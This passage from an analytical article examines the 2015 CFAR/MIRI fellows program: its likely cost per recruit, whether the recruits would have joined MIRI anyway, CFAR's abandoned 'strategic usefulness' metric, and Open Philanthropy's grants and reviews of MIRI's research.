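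Two researchers for under $100,000 comes to under $50,000 each. But the commenter gave a general standard and did not say what the program had cost.

Civic Intelligence's *Center for Applied Rationality*, an online copy of the data in CFAR's 2015 tax return, splits CFAR's program spending into main workshops, research and training, a summer program for gifted high school students, and "all other programs". The fellows program isn't listed separately and fits best in the last category, which cost CFAR $77,242 and brought in $159,711. If that category includes the whole program, the program cost CFAR less than $39,000 for each of the two researchers.

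That seems too cheap. CFAR's four main workshops that year lasted four days and cost about $94,000 each, including staff wages. A three-week program is unlikely to have cost less than one of them, even with fewer people, so CFAR probably recorded some of the expense elsewhere. For instance, it may have counted the cost of the new curriculum under research and training.

MIRI's cost was the fee it paid CFAR, which may have exceeded CFAR's expenses. CFAR told donors that its basic costs averaged $40,000 a month, or $480,000 a year. Donations covered a bit over half, and the rest came from MIRI's fee and about $123,000 in net revenue from the main workshops. That leaves at most about $117,000 for the fee, although CFAR may have counted only what remained of the fee after paying for things like the venue. The full fee could easily have been above or below $100,000.

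There is a firmer limit on the cost of the second program. According to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2016), all of MIRI's outreach that year cost $105,570, including the fellows program, a month-long colloquium series and six research workshops. But MIRI ran the fellows program, which was shorter than the first, jointly with CFAR, and the return does not show how they divided the costs.

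None of these sums includes what CFAR gave up. It ran four main workshops in 2015, down from nine in 2014, and its net revenue from them fell by about $107,000. It is unclear how much of that drop was due to the fellows program. The sums also leave out the three weeks of time the fellows gave, which MIRI did not pay for.

The commenter also wrote that several other fellows had been willing to join MIRI, and that the commenter would have voted to hire them if MIRI had had more money and staff. If so, by the end of July MIRI lacked money and staff as well as talent, which complicates the case for the program. MIRI's tax return fits this account, since it describes 2016 as a year of slower growth in which MIRI concentrated on integrating the researchers it already had.

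### Whether they would have joined anyway

Dividing the cost by two assumes that neither researcher would have come to MIRI without the program. Soares claimed this for only one of them, which doubles the cost per researcher. The program's value also depends on what a recruit would otherwise have done. Scott Garrabrant thought it had probably brought him to MIRI about half a year sooner. If that was its only effect, MIRI gained about six months of his work, but if he would otherwise have taken a postdoc and stayed in combinatorics, it gained more than eight years.

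CFAR also chose people who were likely to join. CFAR acknowledges that Garrabrant was already working on MIRI's problems, and MIRI could have recruited him through its workshops instead. MIRI did not try to separate the program's effect from that of the workshops.

A comparison group would have helped, but counting hires in a group this small still could not have settled the argument. Suppose CFAR had found 28 equally good applicants, admitted 14 at random, and later saw two of the 28 join MIRI. Even if the program had no effect, both recruits would be among the 14 fellows about 24 percent of the time. Testing skills might have settled the argument, because every participant would have provided evidence. One reader of the exchange suggested that this could be simple, since even practising logic problems from a textbook ought to make people better at formal logic.

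### The abandoned metric

CFAR's first two goals for 2015 were to create a metric of participants' "strategic usefulness" before and after training, and to start tracking it. It did both, but found the metric "too unwieldy and too interpersonally tricky" to use regularly. It did not explain the interpersonal problem, but a low score might have upset participants.

CFAR had mostly dropped some of its goals to run the fellows program. In December, it said it had probably met the third goal, which was vague. It had not checked whether it had met the fourth and fifth, but promised to check. It reported no before-and-after scores for the fellows.

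Participants in CFAR's ordinary workshops typically gave 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they came. The mathematician mentioned these ratings to explain why nobody should hold a free, experimental program to the same standard. High ratings would not have answered the sceptical participant, because people can be very glad they attended something that taught them no new skills.

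### The charge of recruitment

The first version of CFAR's post said only that improving people's scores "no longer made sense" as a focus. One commenter found this alarming because CFAR had set out to measure whether it was succeeding, built the measure, and then thrown it away. The commenter wrote that this would be reasonable if CFAR had been measuring the wrong thing, but that an organisation would also do this if the numbers were bad and it wanted to hide them.

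The commenter wrote that CFAR seemed to be moving from workshops that improved people's thinking to workshops that "funnel people into MIRI", and that it now taught that rationality involved "deep caring" about the world. They said this might all be fine, but it looked a little too much like a change from "rationality enhancer" to "cult recruitment vehicle".

CFAR replied with an apology for the wording. The staff had also disliked the passage and were already discussing it when the comment appeared, and they had since rewritten it. They blamed the post's length, its many editors and too little sleep. In the new text they were more candid, giving the reasons for dropping the metric and admitting that two goals had gone unchecked. Their reply did not address the part about recruitment.

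The commenter was right that the program was partly a recruiting effort, though neither organisation had hidden this. In July, *MIRI’s 2015 Summer Fundraiser* (2015) had told donors that MIRI planned to hire from it. CFAR's December post also proposed more programs to fill gaps at particular organisations. But the same post suggests that CFAR was not turning entirely to such programs, because it hoped to bring roughly 1,000 new people through its general workshops in 2016, nearly ten times as many as before.

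CFAR later moved in the direction the commenter described. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, its staff announced a change of mission but left open how much of a change it was. Leah, who had taught at CFAR for a year, recalled that some of her colleagues worked there because they thought it was their best way to reduce threats to humanity's survival. That was not her reason, and she told people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain". Evidently an instructor could work at CFAR without thinking of it as a source of AI researchers, even if others there did.

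### Open Philanthropy's assessments

The most detailed outside opinion came from Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellows program "appears to have been successful in recruiting researchers" for MIRI. It considered CFAR's management below its usual standard for grantees and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the program as a possible exception.

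This opinion was not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy had spoken several times with Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, and with other contacts in the same community. It also listed CFAR's fundraising post among its sources. It planned to follow up on whether the program had led to new hires at MIRI.

More important, the funder came to value the hires less. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that helping MIRI recruit might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had finished evaluating MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was still quite unsure.

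If the program caused exactly one mathematician to join MIRI, whether that was worth $100,000 depends on the value of MIRI's research. The program was a bargain if the research had a real chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe. If the research was worth little, the program spent the money on moving a capable person away from other work, and recruiting more people would have increased the waste. Garrabrant would otherwise have worked in pure mathematics, so the field of AI safety lost nothing by his choice.

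For its evaluation of MIRI, Open Philanthropy examined five recent results. It asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute much. Garrabrant was an author of three of the five, so the review was partly an assessment of the program's best-known recruit. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics took part, but only two people reviewed logical induction, since MIRI had not yet written it up.

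The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors compared the work as a whole to what an unsupervised, intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

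MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. MIRI could use such a prediction to dismiss almost any bad review, but Open Philanthropy took the difficulty of evaluating the work seriously. It noted that few people were clearly qualified to judge, and that Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about them.

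In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It explained that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several others in the field. It was still sceptical on balance, given its advisors' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

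Two of the 2015 fellows, Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, helped write the work that changed Open Philanthropy's mind, which is probably the best outside evidence in the program's favour. It supports Soares's decision to judge the program by its best participants, provided they would not have done the same work without the program.

### The later programs

CFAR and MIRI ran the program every summer through 2019. They also gave applicants more notice than in 2015. The fifth program ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California, and applications closed on 31 March, more than four months before it began.

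By then they had added AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a shorter, five-day course held about every two months. It also combined rationality training with material on AI safety, but the summer program remained more mathematical. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning. A course for computer scientists was one way to reach different people, whether or not CFAR created it for that reason.

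MIRI kept running the program after seeing the results of 2015, which is better evidence of success than its praise because the later programs required money and its researchers' time. But the people who decided to continue were largely those who had called the first program a success, and one good recruit every year or two might have been enough to convince them. The later programs were also different, since they were shorter from 2016 on. The fact that MIRI ran five programs does not make it any clearer whether the 2015 fellows learned new skills.

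The workshops for computer scientists stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not resume when vaccines arrived. A member of CFAR's staff explained that the main reason was that MIRI had discontinued the research programs it wanted to hire for. MIRI had been covering the workshops' direct expenses and lending researchers to help run them because it hoped to recruit for those programs.
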